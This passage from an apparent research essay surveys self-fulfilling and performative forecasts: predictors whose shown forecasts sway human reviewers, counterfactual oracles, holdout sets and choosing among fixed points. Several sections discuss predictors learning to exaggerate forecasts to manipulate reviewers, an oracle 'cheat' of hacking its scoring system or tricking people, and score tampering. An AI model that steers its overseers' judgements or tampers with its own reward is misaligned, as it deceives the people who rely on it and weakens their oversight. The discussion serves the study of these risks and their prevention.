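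Reinforcement learning can teach a predictor to use its influence without anyone intending it. The model tries various forecasts, receives a score for each one after the verdict, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The score already reflects the forecast's effect on the reviewer, so nobody has to calculate that effect. With the reviewer at w = 0.5, forecasts of 100% score 0.60 on average and forecasts of 60% score 0.52, so training makes forecasts of 100% more common.

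How reliably this happens depends on the size of the advantage. At w = 0.5, by the two-standard-error rule, it takes about 420 drafts with each forecast to show that 100% scores better than 60%. At w = 0.25, where the best forecast is 65%, it takes about 80,000 drafts with each to show that 65% scores better than 60%. Training with mildly deferential reviewers might never detect such a small advantage.

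Hudson lists other routes, including selection among models. Suppose a company tries two forecasters on live drafts with the w = 0.5 reviewer and keeps the one with the better score. The first always shows 60% and is exactly right. The second always shows 100% and is off by 20 points, but it scores 0.60 to the first's 0.52. If the reviewer hadn't seen the forecasts, the first would have won by 0.52 to 0.20. The company can therefore end up picking the forecaster with more influence even if neither has learned anything about influence.

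In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection in simple simulations. In one, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so zero was the most accurate prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removed all the randomness from the first number in the next round. Such a prediction increased the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round, but eliminated the error due to the first number's variance in the next.

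Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best. Learners in large populations often came to use the trick, although each was still trained by gradient descent. More frequent replacement also made this more likely.

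The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a program played against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The programs were meant to maximize only their reward in the current round, and so to defect. Population-based training again produced cooperation, as did Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. In three of five runs, the Q-learning program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. When a program repeatedly cooperates, each round's reward includes the benefit of its previous move, which the program attributes to its current one.

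Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment mostly fixed the problem in both tests, because each learner's influence then benefited a rival. Rotation didn't work well in a third simulation, of a news recommender whose suggestions changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. There, population-based training improved accuracy but also made the readership change faster. Krueger and colleagues built the recommender's effect on readers into the simulation, so it only shows that selection can amplify an existing influence.

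In the first two tests, influence increased reward only in later rounds, so a learner that optimized only for the current round gained nothing from it. The reviewer's case is harder in this respect because a forecast on the reviewer's screen affects the verdict that determines the forecast's score. Making the predictor short-sighted therefore does not protect against exaggerated approval forecasts.

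Hudson's other routes depend on what a model has learned to do internally. A model might estimate how each of several forecasts would score once the reviewer had seen it, then show the one with the highest estimate. It could also learn a rule that becomes harmful only after training. On old verdicts that no forecast influenced, "state the true probability" and "state whatever will score best" produce identical answers. The two rules give different answers when the model's forecasts start to reach reviewers. Stating the true probability is the simpler rule, which is some reason to expect training to produce it, but accuracy on the old verdicts can't confirm that it has.

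### Language models trained to forecast

Developers already train language models with forecasting scores as rewards. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the most direct method, which bases the reward on the squared gap between the model's forecast and the outcome (the Brier score). Earlier projects that trained on outcomes improved this score by 5–10%. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) also reports better forecasts after training on resolved real-world outcomes, using reasoning that the models generated themselves.

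*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several proper scores as training rewards and tested the models on 965 new questions. Every trained model had a lower Brier score and better calibration than the original model. The models trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each did best on the score they were trained on. This is weak evidence that training fits a model to the particular score used as its reward, which would matter if that score also rewarded influence.

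These experiments measured accuracy on questions about events that a research model's forecast is very unlikely to affect, so they don't show whether the same models would exploit a reviewer who reads their forecasts. To test this, a developer could use reinforcement learning to train a model with a simulated averaging reviewer whose unaided rate is 60%. A model that ignores its influence should stay at 60% whatever weight the reviewer gives its forecast. One that exploits its influence should move towards 65% at a weight of 0.25, 80% at 0.4 and 100% at 0.5.

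Exaggerated forecasts alone don't show that a model is exploiting its influence. *Advancing Event Forecasting* warns that training on outcomes for too long can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and treats this as a sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. A developer who finds that reviewers are seeing overconfident forecasts would have to check whether the model is just as overconfident when nobody can see its forecasts.

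### Predict-O-Matic

Much of the early debate about whether a predictor would use its influence took place on internet forums. In October 2019 Abram Demski published a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Its characters argue about a machine that learns to predict almost anything. An intern worries that several predictions could each come true if the machine made them, and that it will have to pick one. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its answers to resemble past observations, and that it might keep changing them without ever reaching a self-fulfilling prophecy. Demski didn't intend any of the characters to be completely right.

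Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a machine like this would ignore its own influence by default. A learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data, and it can't take a forecast into account before computing it. John_Maxwell compares it with a famous stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. The analyst might realise that saying so would make investors sell, and look for something to write that would still be true once published. A program won't take this extra step unless something in its design or training adds it.

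Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training might lead a model to recognise itself. A model that needs to predict its own behaviour would have to store that information twice unless it used the same machinery to predict and to represent itself, and training tends to favour simpler models. John_Maxwell replied that a model could have this machinery without recognising it as itself. They didn't settle the point, but reinforcement learning and selection can reward influence even in a model that doesn't recognise itself as the source of the forecasts.

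Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, distinguished training on a fixed dataset from letting the machine predict the future and scoring it on what happens next. Finnveden expected the second method to produce self-fulfilling predictions. According to the calculations above, it would usually produce forecasts more extreme than the self-fulfilling ones, unless the reviewer defers completely.

Vanessa Kosoy gave an example of drift towards predictability without any reward for it. A machine announces either A or B at random, according to its estimated probabilities for the two. Announcing B always makes B happen, while announcing A makes A happen 99% of the time. The machine is trained on how often each outcome occurs, as if its announcements had no effect. A occurs slightly less often than the machine announces it, so the machine gradually stops announcing it. This is ordinary retraining with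 a slope of 0.99, and the share of A takes about 69 rounds to halve. The outcome becomes perfectly predictable only because of that 1% difference. If announcing A were the more reliable of the two, the machine would end up always announcing A.

John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how a predictor can reach a fixed point without identifying itself as the predictor. It might treat some forecasting system as always right, and revise its predicted future until that system's forecast matches the events that follow it. The system could be the predictor itself or a competitor.

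The predictor might instead simulate a forecaster that simulates another forecaster, and so on, until the innermost simulation fails. Each layer predicts how people would react to the forecast from the layer below, which amounts to a round of retraining. With enough layers, the forecast could get close to a fixed point before anyone reads it.

The simplest case is repeated use. Suppose a reviewer doubts a forecast and asks for another, and the predictor knows which forecast the reviewer saw before. It predicts the reviewer's response to that previous forecast, the reviewer asks again, and the forecasts can gradually settle on a fixed point. The final forecast is accurate in all these cases, so this problem seems different from the exaggeration that comes from rewarding influence.

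### Predictors that ignore their own influence

A developer worried about this influence might want a *consequence-blind* predictor, which chooses its forecast without considering the forecast's effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue for a version of this as a general approach to AI safety. Their proposed Predictor may know that people will react to its answers, and may even forecast how, but training never rewards or penalises it for what happens as a result.

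In what they call consequence-invariant training, every update depends only on a fixed dataset and the system's starting assumptions. The Predictor's answers never produce new training data, and developers don't use the results of deployment to choose later versions. This rules out reinforcement learning on live verdicts and the contest between two forecasters described above. They also criticise the usual training on human feedback, because it directly rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluator's preferences.

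Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get past a built-in check on harmful answers, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare among the models that training starts from, and training does not directly favour them.

The argument applies better to large disasters that require many coordinated errors than to a forecast shown to a reviewer, where a single number in the wrong place can change a verdict and a small exaggeration could easily arise by chance. The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues specify that one part must separate statements of fact from records of what people have said, but they don't provide an algorithm for it. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse.

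Removing the reward for influence doesn't remove the influence. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to inform them, and therefore to influence them. Even a forecast based only on past verdicts made without a forecast changes how often the three-fixed-point reviewer approves. A predictor that accounts for the reviewer's reaction has three accurate answers to choose from. If it is scored on live outcomes, it could pick whichever answer scores best. A disinterested predictor lacks that incentive but still has to give an answer.

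A company could also lose the protection just by keeping its predictor up to date. Once it adds verdicts that reviewers gave after reading the forecasts, the dataset is no longer fixed and the predictor's past answers become part of its training data. Even if no step rewards influence, the company is back to repeated retraining.

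## Training on verdicts given without sight of the prediction

A company can keep its predictor up to date by hiding the forecast from the reviewer on a random sample of drafts and training only on the verdicts for those drafts. The predictor is then trained to predict only the reviewer's unaided verdict, and influencing the reviewer no longer improves its score.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this method for a far more dangerous predictor. They assumed an oracle so capable that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it from confinement, and looked for a way to reward useful answers without rewarding that one. Their *counterfactual oracle* handles each question like this:

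1. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random draw determines whether the answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an *erasure*, and it happens with some small probability.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. People never read the answer.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

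Write F for the outcome, o for the answer and S for a proper scoring rule, and let I be 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

The expected score is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the average score after an erasure. The probability is constant, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. After an erasure, the answer can't change F because nobody has read it, so the scoring rule rewards honesty as usual. The best answer is therefore the average value of F when the answer stays hidden.

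For an approval forecast, that average is the unaided approval rate. With the averaging reviewer who gives the forecast half the weight, a forecast of 100% outscored the honest 60% only because the reviewer saw it. If the company hides one forecast in ten and scores only the hidden ones, the average reward per draft is 0.052 for the honest forecast and 0.020 for the exaggerated one, so exaggerating no longer increases the reward.

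*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle can't increase its reward by changing the first.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0 when the prediction was hidden. When it was public, a company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 got a public prediction of 6 and then earned 7.8. The self-confirming prediction for that company was 10.5.

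The averaging reviewer doesn't cause this mismatch, because the two weights add up to 1 rather than 1.3, so the unaided rate is self-confirming. Training on hidden verdicts therefore produces the self-confirming forecast as soon as there are enough of them, without the many rounds that ordinary retraining can need.

### Supervised learning on random cases

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the design in ordinary machine learning terms. An erasure means that the current case becomes a training example. Whoever labels the example may see the question but not the predictor's answer. Training continues for as long as the system is in use, with examples chosen at random.

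Paul Christiano had already described almost the same method in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where he explains why the random draw should come after the prediction. If the predictor can't foresee the draw, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the cases where people use its answers. Training on old verdicts doesn't guarantee this, since the company's standards or the mix of drafts may have changed since reviewers gave them. Christiano expects that a less demanding method will usually be enough, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to choose their training data.

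His *human in the counterfactual loop* goes further by replacing most human verdicts with predictions. Whenever an automated system needs human feedback, it consults a person with a probability of perhaps 0.001%, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what that person would have said. A million decisions would then require about ten human verdicts. The person never sees the prediction, so it can't sway them. They can also spend far longer on each case than a reviewer who has to judge them all. Christiano notes that consultations can't be too rare, because people who are hardly ever consulted may forget what they are supposed to do, and a weak predictor needs regular examples.

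Hiding answers removes the reward for influencing readers, but the trained model may still look for other ways to raise its score. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner pointed out that the score comes from a physical machine, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Wei Dai agreed that a model trying to be accurate and a model trying to get a good recorded score would behave identically in training as long as no tampering occurred. Tampering is a serious worry with the oracle Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind, but it is unlikely from a model that can only show a reviewer a percentage.

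### Four oracles on one curve

In 2019 Armstrong simulated the counterfactual oracle alongside three alternatives. Each predicted a number x between −5 and 5, and its loss was the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The outcome was random, and its average depended on the prediction:

- 2x + 2, for x up to −1
- x + 1, for x between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3, for x above 1

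This curve has a repelling fixed point at −2, where the slope is 2, and an attracting one at 4, where the slope is about −0.83. Outcomes were also more predictable for some predictions than for others, with a standard deviation of 0 for predictions below −2.5, 1 between −2.5 and 1, and x above that. Armstrong added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss was zero, to represent cheating, such as hacking the scoring system or tricking the people involved.

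The first oracle ignored its own influence. It started with a random prediction, then predicted the average of all the outcomes it had seen, for 10,000 steps. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it settled at 4, and in the other 30.7% it got stuck at the boundary, −5. These shares are close to those expected from a random start, because 70% of the range lies above the repelling fixed point. Armstrong noted that this oracle did worse after converging than while learning.

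The second oracle followed Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal for a safe design, a *low-bandwidth* oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers. Here the list was the whole numbers from −5 to 5. The oracle tried them for 1,000 steps and then repeated whichever had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. Predicting −2 is right on average, but the outcome varies, while predicting −3 always produces −4 and so is always wrong by 1. Both have an average loss of 1, so the choice between them depended on chance.

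The third, *high-bandwidth* oracle worked the same way but could choose from 101 values, in steps of 0.1. This let it find both the best honest prediction, −2.5, which has a loss of 0.25, and the cheat at 2.5, which it then used for the rest of the run.

At each step, there was a one in ten chance that the counterfactual oracle's prediction would be erased and replaced with 0 before it could affect the outcome. The average outcome after a 0 is 1. The oracle averaged only the outcomes that followed erasures, so its prediction quickly settled at 1.

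| Design | Final prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 4 (69.3% of runs) or −5 (30.7%) | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | −2 (50.3%) or −3 (49.7%) | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 1 when hidden, 2 when shown |

The last entry, like the others, includes the random variation in the outcome. When people see the prediction of 1, the outcome averages 2, so the counterfactual oracle's prediction is too low by 1 on average in the cases where anyone uses it. But its loss in those cases is an eighth of the loss at 4, where the prediction is right on average but the outcomes vary much more.

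Armstrong chose the curve to make the designs behave differently, and added the cheat to it by hand. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how often a real predictor would find a cheat. It does show that giving an oracle more possible answers can make it worse if the score rewards influence.

### What happens once the reviewer sees it

For the reviewer with self-confirming forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, training on verdicts given without sight of the forecast produces a forecast of 47.6%, the reviewer's unaided approval rate. Showing the reviewer this forecast lowers the approval rate to 44.6%. Training on more of these verdicts won't close the 3-point gap, because the forecast already exactly matches the approval rate when it is hidden.

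The figure of 47.6% holds only if a blank screen affects this reviewer in the same way as a forecast of 50%, which may not be the case. If the reviewer approved 55% of drafts with a blank screen, training on those verdicts would produce a forecast of 55%, and the reviewer would approve 53.8% of drafts when shown that forecast.

Either error is small, and a developer who leaves it alone keeps the approval rate within a few points of the reviewer's own opinion. Trying to remove it by retraining on the verdicts that reviewers gave after seeing the forecast risks a much larger error. The slide to 10% under repeated retraining began this way, with 55% followed by 53.8%.

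Another temptation is to pool hidden and shown verdicts, because hidden ones are scarce. For the reviewer with an unaided rate of 47.6%, repeated retraining on a mixture leads to these results:

| Share of training verdicts given after seeing the forecast | Final forecast | Approval rate when shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| 10% | 47.3% | 44.2% |
| 50% | 43.8% | 40.0% |
| 80% | 26.5% | 21.3% |
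| 90% | 17.2% | 13.9% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A company that hides one forecast in ten but trains on every verdict loses most of the benefit of hiding, because judges saw the forecast for 90% of its training verdicts (the 90% row). A small share of such verdicts does almost no harm.

Verdicts given after seeing the prediction may still be useful in other ways. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove limits on how well a model can generalise when its predictions affect the people it learns from, the wider population, or both. They find a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks better on the sample than it performs on the population. But they find that retraining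 on affected samples can improve the guarantees on generalisation.

### The price of a hidden forecast

Medical researchers have studied the harm that hiding predictions can do most closely, because a doctor who doesn't see a risk score may miss a patient who needs treatment. They need a group of patients whose doctors see no score, usually called a *holdout set*, for a reason similar to the reviewer's. A high score leads to treatment, which lowers the risk, so a model refitted to the results underestimates the danger such patients would face without treatment.

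Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large this group should be. A simplified version of their calculation goes as follows. Suppose that going without the score costs each held-out patient an amount d, and that a model trained on n held-out patients makes errors that cost each of the N other patients a/n. The total cost is

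dn + aN/n

which is lowest when n = √(aN/d). Four times as many patients therefore require a holdout set only twice as large, and the share of patients who go without a score shrinks as the population grows.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their full method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In a population with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout set had 10,271 pregnancies (2.6%; 90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, gave 13,313. The expected numbers of pre-eclampsia cases were 8,172 and 8,164, so the choice between the two sizes hardly matters. They advise erring on the large side, because expected harm can rise much faster when the holdout set is too small than when it is too large.

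They also compared holdout sets with the alternatives, assuming that the true risks keep drifting. With a well-chosen holdout size and updating schedule, the total harm to patients grows in proportion to N^(2/3). If the hospital never updates the score, or refits it to patients whose doctors saw it, the harm grows at least in proportion to N. In a large enough population, holding some patients out is therefore better for patients as a whole.

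Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency hospital admissions, shows how hard it is to add a holdout set late. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, the score is meant to estimate the risk under normal care, as if doctors had no score. But Scottish GPs already see an earlier version and may act on it, so the recorded admissions may understate that risk.

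A company that hides approval forecasts usually loses less than a hospital would by hiding its forecasts, because the company's reviewer still judges the draft and lacks only whatever help the forecast would have given. On the difficult sentences in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, hiding the AI's output on 1,000 such sentences would cause about 25 extra mistakes.

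The delay may be the bigger drawback. To measure an approval rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points at two standard errors, the company needs about 1,100 verdicts on similar drafts, each given without sight of the forecast. If it hides one forecast in ten, it has to review about 11,000 such drafts to collect them.

The random draw also has to be binding. Hudson discusses a similar scheme, in which a decision maker gets honest forecasts about every option by sometimes choosing at random, and objects that people often can't commit to taking an option if they think it is bad enough. Committing to hide a forecast is much easier. But a manager who switches the forecast back on whenever a draft looks important will have a predictor that has never trained on important drafts.

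There are several ways to choose the hidden cases. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three for patients:

- Picking individuals at random gives the least biased data, but normally without their consent.
- Picking whole hospitals or regions means that everyone in the same place gets the same care. It also makes care depend on where patients live, and the chosen places may be untypical.
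- Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices best, but volunteers tend to differ from everyone else, and a model trained on them may be less accurate for the groups that rarely volunteer.

A company could hide forecasts on random drafts, hide them from randomly chosen reviewers, or let reviewers opt out of seeing them. Reviewers who distrust the system would probably opt out most often, and the standards they apply without a forecast may not be typical.

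A holdout set also can't come from cases picked afterwards because the prediction seemed to have no effect. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues rule out using patients who had a score but received no treatment. For the same reason, a company can't use the drafts on which reviewers overruled the forecast. Reviewers felt most strongly about those drafts, and a predictor trained on them would learn that reviewers nearly always disagree with it.

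*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the imagined world it uses for planning. No real answers have to be hidden, but the oracle then depends on its model of how people behave when they get no answer. Without cases where answers are actually hidden, nobody can check that model against current behaviour.

### A forecast of something that won't happen

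*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* raises a basic objection to counterfactual questions, which assume that nobody reads the oracle's answer. People who consult an oracle know that they will read its answer, so the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a different world from the one the reader is in. The reviewer who sees a prediction of 47.6% and then approves 44.6% of drafts is a mild case of this.

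Sometimes, though, we need to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, where doctors treat more intensively the higher the score. A self-confirming score might be 30%, which would be accurate because it would lead to moderate treatment that left the risk at 30%. But the doctor needs to know that the risk without treatment is 50%. Similarly, a developer who wants to know what people think of a draft needs the verdict they would give without seeing a prediction.

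The objection is stronger when someone needs to know what will actually happen, for example to plan how many approved replies to send. The company can train a second predictor on verdicts given after the reviewer has seen a forecast, and hide its output from the reviewer. In the running example, the reviewer would see the first predictor's 47.6%, and the planners would use the second predictor's 44.6%. The difference also measures how much the forecast is influencing the reviewer. Showing the reviewer the second number instead would be a mistake, because it would restart the retraining loop.

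The label on the screen should then match what the number means. It should read "reviewers who see no forecast approve 48% of drafts like this" rather than "Chance of approval: 48%", because only the first remains true once the reviewer has read the number.

### When hidden forecasts leak

A forecast can influence a verdict even if the reviewer never sees it beside the draft. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who can't see an answer will probably ask again, perhaps in different words. The outcome recorded for the hidden answer then reflects an answer they did see. Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle could predict both the second query and what happens when people read its answer.

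In a review queue, a company could easily train by accident on verdicts from reviewers who had seen a forecast. Suppose the system hides the forecast on a draft, the reviewer sends the draft back for a small correction, and the new version arrives with a forecast of 30% on display. The final verdict may then be influenced by that forecast, so the company shouldn't record it as the outcome for the first draft. The company can avoid this problem by choosing at random once per customer request, rather than once per draft, whether to hide the forecast. If the forecast is hidden on the first draft, it then stays hidden on every later version.

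A leak has the same effect as pooling, so the earlier table shows roughly how much leaks matter. If reviewers have effectively seen the forecast on 10% of the supposedly hidden drafts, the final forecast drops only from 47.6% to 47.3%. Some leaks are therefore tolerable, as long as they affect only a small minority of the hidden drafts.

Reviewers may also learn the predictor's tendencies and apply them even when its prediction is hidden. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss the same problem with doctors who learn how a score behaves. They don't consider it serious, because the next update can adjust to a lasting change in doctors' habits as it would to any other drift. That makes sense when the aim is to predict illness under current practice, but it is less reassuring when the aim is to find out what people think, because the predictor would then be trained on opinions it had helped to form.

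One way to limit this is to have some reviewers who never see forecasts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest dividing doctors this way, though it brings back the risk that the chosen group isn't typical. They also suggest giving held-out patients a placeholder score based on no data, such as an expert's general estimate, without telling doctors which patients these are. The placeholder must be chosen carefully when the reviewer is deferential. For the reviewer in the running example, a placeholder of 50% on hidden drafts gives a training target of 47.6%, but a placeholder of 90% gives a target of 90%, so the developer would have unintentionally chosen the verdict.

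### Several forecasters at once

Hiding one forecast doesn't help much if the reviewer can see another. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will see its own answer, but people can still see the other's. If both oracles give the same fixed-point answer, meaning one that comes true once people see it, each answer is the best response to the other. Self-fulfilling predictions therefore return, even though neither oracle gains from its own influence.

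The same thing can happen when two predictors forecast the same reviewer's verdicts and the reviewer still sees one forecast whenever the system hides the other. Each predictor then learns the approval rate that follows the other's forecast. If both start at 47.6%, their forecasts fall to 10% along the same path as in ordinary retraining.

Within one company, the solution is to hide both forecasts on the same drafts. If each predictor has its own one-in-ten draw, both forecasts are hidden on only about 100 of every 10,000 drafts, while a shared draw hides both on about 1,000. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested the same for independent oracles, but competing organisations would have to agree to it. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding the problem completely would require a model to make predictions about a world in which no oracles can exist, and that nobody knows how to train a model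 to do this. A company has a small version of this problem if its reviewers can paste drafts into a public chatbot and ask for an opinion.

### When the forecast would have helped

Hidden training teaches the predictor to match unaided reviewers, including their mistakes. If seeing an AI's output makes people better judges, the unaided verdict is the wrong target. In Jain and colleagues' study, even the majority verdict of unaided raters was right only 80.6% of the time overall, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checking model, so a predictor that perfectly imitated the raters would be less accurate than that model.

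An independent judge is valuable even if the model is more accurate overall. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict on everything except the 280 difficult sentences, where they used the majority verdict of unaided raters. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than the model or the raters achieved alone, because the raters' accuracy fell less than the model's on the sentences where the model was unsure. If the raters had copied the model, combining the two would not have raised accuracy.

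Showing raters the model's verdict reduces this independence. On those 280 sentences, the model and an unaided rater were both wrong about 15% of the time. This rose to about 22% when the rater could see the model's reasoning and verdicts. A developer who relies on disagreement between human and model to catch errors would miss more of them, even though raters who saw the model's output were slightly more accurate overall.

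But raters can be helped without seeing the model's verdict. When Jain and colleagues gave raters only search results and quotations for the difficult sentences, the combined system's accuracy rose to 91.3%. These raters shared no more of the model's errors than unaided raters did. A company could do the same with its hidden drafts, giving reviewers the relevant customer records and company rules but no forecast. The predictor would then be trained to predict the verdicts of informed reviewers it had not influenced.

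This compromise may not last. The evidence stopped improving the raters' accuracy as they gained practice, so a company would have to keep testing whether it still helped. A model can also influence the reviewer without displaying a verdict, by selecting only quotations that support its conclusion. Hiding the forecast would not remove that influence from the training data.

Because the company needs relatively few hidden verdicts, it can also improve their quality by using experienced reviewers, allowing plenty of time, or having several people judge each draft separately and taking the majority view. Majorities in the fact-checking study were 5.5 points more accurate than single raters, so a forecast trained on majority verdicts would give an individual reviewer useful information. It would no longer predict that reviewer's own unaided verdict, and reviewers who knew where it came from would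 have good reason to defer to it.

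## Choosing among stable predictions by rule

A forecast trained on verdicts that the reviewer gave without seeing a forecast can stop being accurate once the reviewer reads it. A company that wants its displayed forecasts to stay accurate can require a fixed point, which is a forecast that remains accurate after the reviewer reads it. If the reviewer has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, the company needs a rule for choosing one of them.

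### What accuracy settles

Requiring a fixed point lets people rely on the number. If the screen shows 90%, a manager can plan on sending nine drafts in ten. The requirement is also fairly easy to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a developer can test whether a model is stable using only the outcomes that model produces. To show that it is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other model on the outcomes each one would produce.

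More than one prediction may be stable. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. Picking one is a decision about her company, and her question gives no basis for making it. Heitzig mainly worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom for its own ends, so the rule for choosing should be fixed in advance.

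Even a unique stable prediction can be bad, and Miller and colleagues prove that the gap between it and the best model can be any size. In their example, a model is a number θ that produces the outcome εθ and has loss −βθ × outcome + γθ²/2. With ε = 0.75 and β = γ = 1, retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ converges to 0. But a model's loss on the outcome it produces is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and keeps falling as θ moves away from 0.

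That loss is not a proper score for a probability. With a yes-or-no forecast and the quadratic score, the gap can't exceed 0.5, because an accurate forecast scores at least 0.5 on average and no forecast averages more than 1. "Worst" also refers only to the predictor's own loss, which doesn't measure whether the right drafts went out.

An accurate prediction can also mislead the people who use it. In Hardt's example, a platform displays a video more prominently when it expects a longer watch time, and the prominence raises the watch time. Suppose the watch time is the video's appeal plus β times the prediction. The stable prediction is then the appeal divided by 1 − β. A video with an appeal of 10 minutes and a β of 0.5 ends up at 20 minutes, while one with an appeal of 8 minutes and a β of 0.75 ends up at 32. Both predictions are right, but the less appealing video ranks first. The averaging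 reviewer avoids this distortion only because the weights on their own view and on the forecast add up to 1.

### Four rules

Suppose that reviewers who see no forecast approve 55% of one kind of draft and 65% of another, and that they respond to displayed forecasts along the same three-fixed-point curve for both. Four possible rules give these forecasts:

| Rule | Origin | Unaided 55% | Unaided 65% |
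|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only attracting points | Inferred from a condition in Oesterheld and colleagues | 10% or 90% | 10% or 90% |
| Retrain from the unaided rate | Simplified from Heitzig | 10% | 90% |
| Take the nearest fixed point | A simple guess; Heitzig rejects a variant | 60% | 60% |
| Take the best consequences | Bengio and colleagues | depends on values | depends on values |

### Accepting only attracting points

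Oesterheld and colleagues prove which fixed points can be stable under retraining, but they don't propose using that condition to choose between fixed points. Used that way, it would eliminate the fixed point at 60%, where the slope is above 1. A developer could check the slope by showing forecasts of 50% and 70%. Approvals rise by 24.2 percentage points between the two, and it takes about 1,000 reviews at each forecast to show that the rise is larger than the 20-point gap between the forecasts.

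The company has a good reason to avoid repelling points even if it never retrains. Suppose new guidelines make the reviewer one percentage point less likely to approve, whatever the forecast. The lowest fixed point falls from 10% to 8.4% and the highest from 90% to 86.8%, but the middle one, which is repelling, rises from 60% to 64.8%. A company that always chose the middle point would respond to stricter guidelines by showing a higher forecast, and its reviewer would approve more drafts.

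The rule still leaves a choice between approving most drafts and rejecting most of them. Attracting points also aren't necessarily permanent. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the probability of an event is an S-shaped function of people's average belief about it. People learn from events but gradually forget old ones, and some make mistakes or are replaced by newcomers with random beliefs. The average belief seems to settle at one fixed point, but sudden reversals keep happening. Their rate is proportional to λe^(−A/λ), where λ is the speed of forgetting and A is a constant. If A is five times λ, halving λ makes reversals about 300 times less frequent.

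Retraining only on small, recent batches is a form of fast forgetting. With 20 reviews per batch, sampling error gives a forecast near 90% a standard deviation of about 9 points. An unlucky run of rejections will eventually push the forecast below 60%, and it will then probably fall to 10%. A return to 90% is much less likely, because 10% is 50 points from the threshold and the standard deviation there is only about 7 points. Over a long enough period, chance alone therefore makes rejection the more likely outcome.

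### Starting from the unaided verdict

The developer could choose between 10% and 90% based on the reviewer's own opinion. The developer would start from the reviewer's approval rate without a forecast and retrain the model until its forecast stopped changing. For the two kinds of draft above, this turns a 10-point difference in independent opinion into an 80-point difference in approvals.

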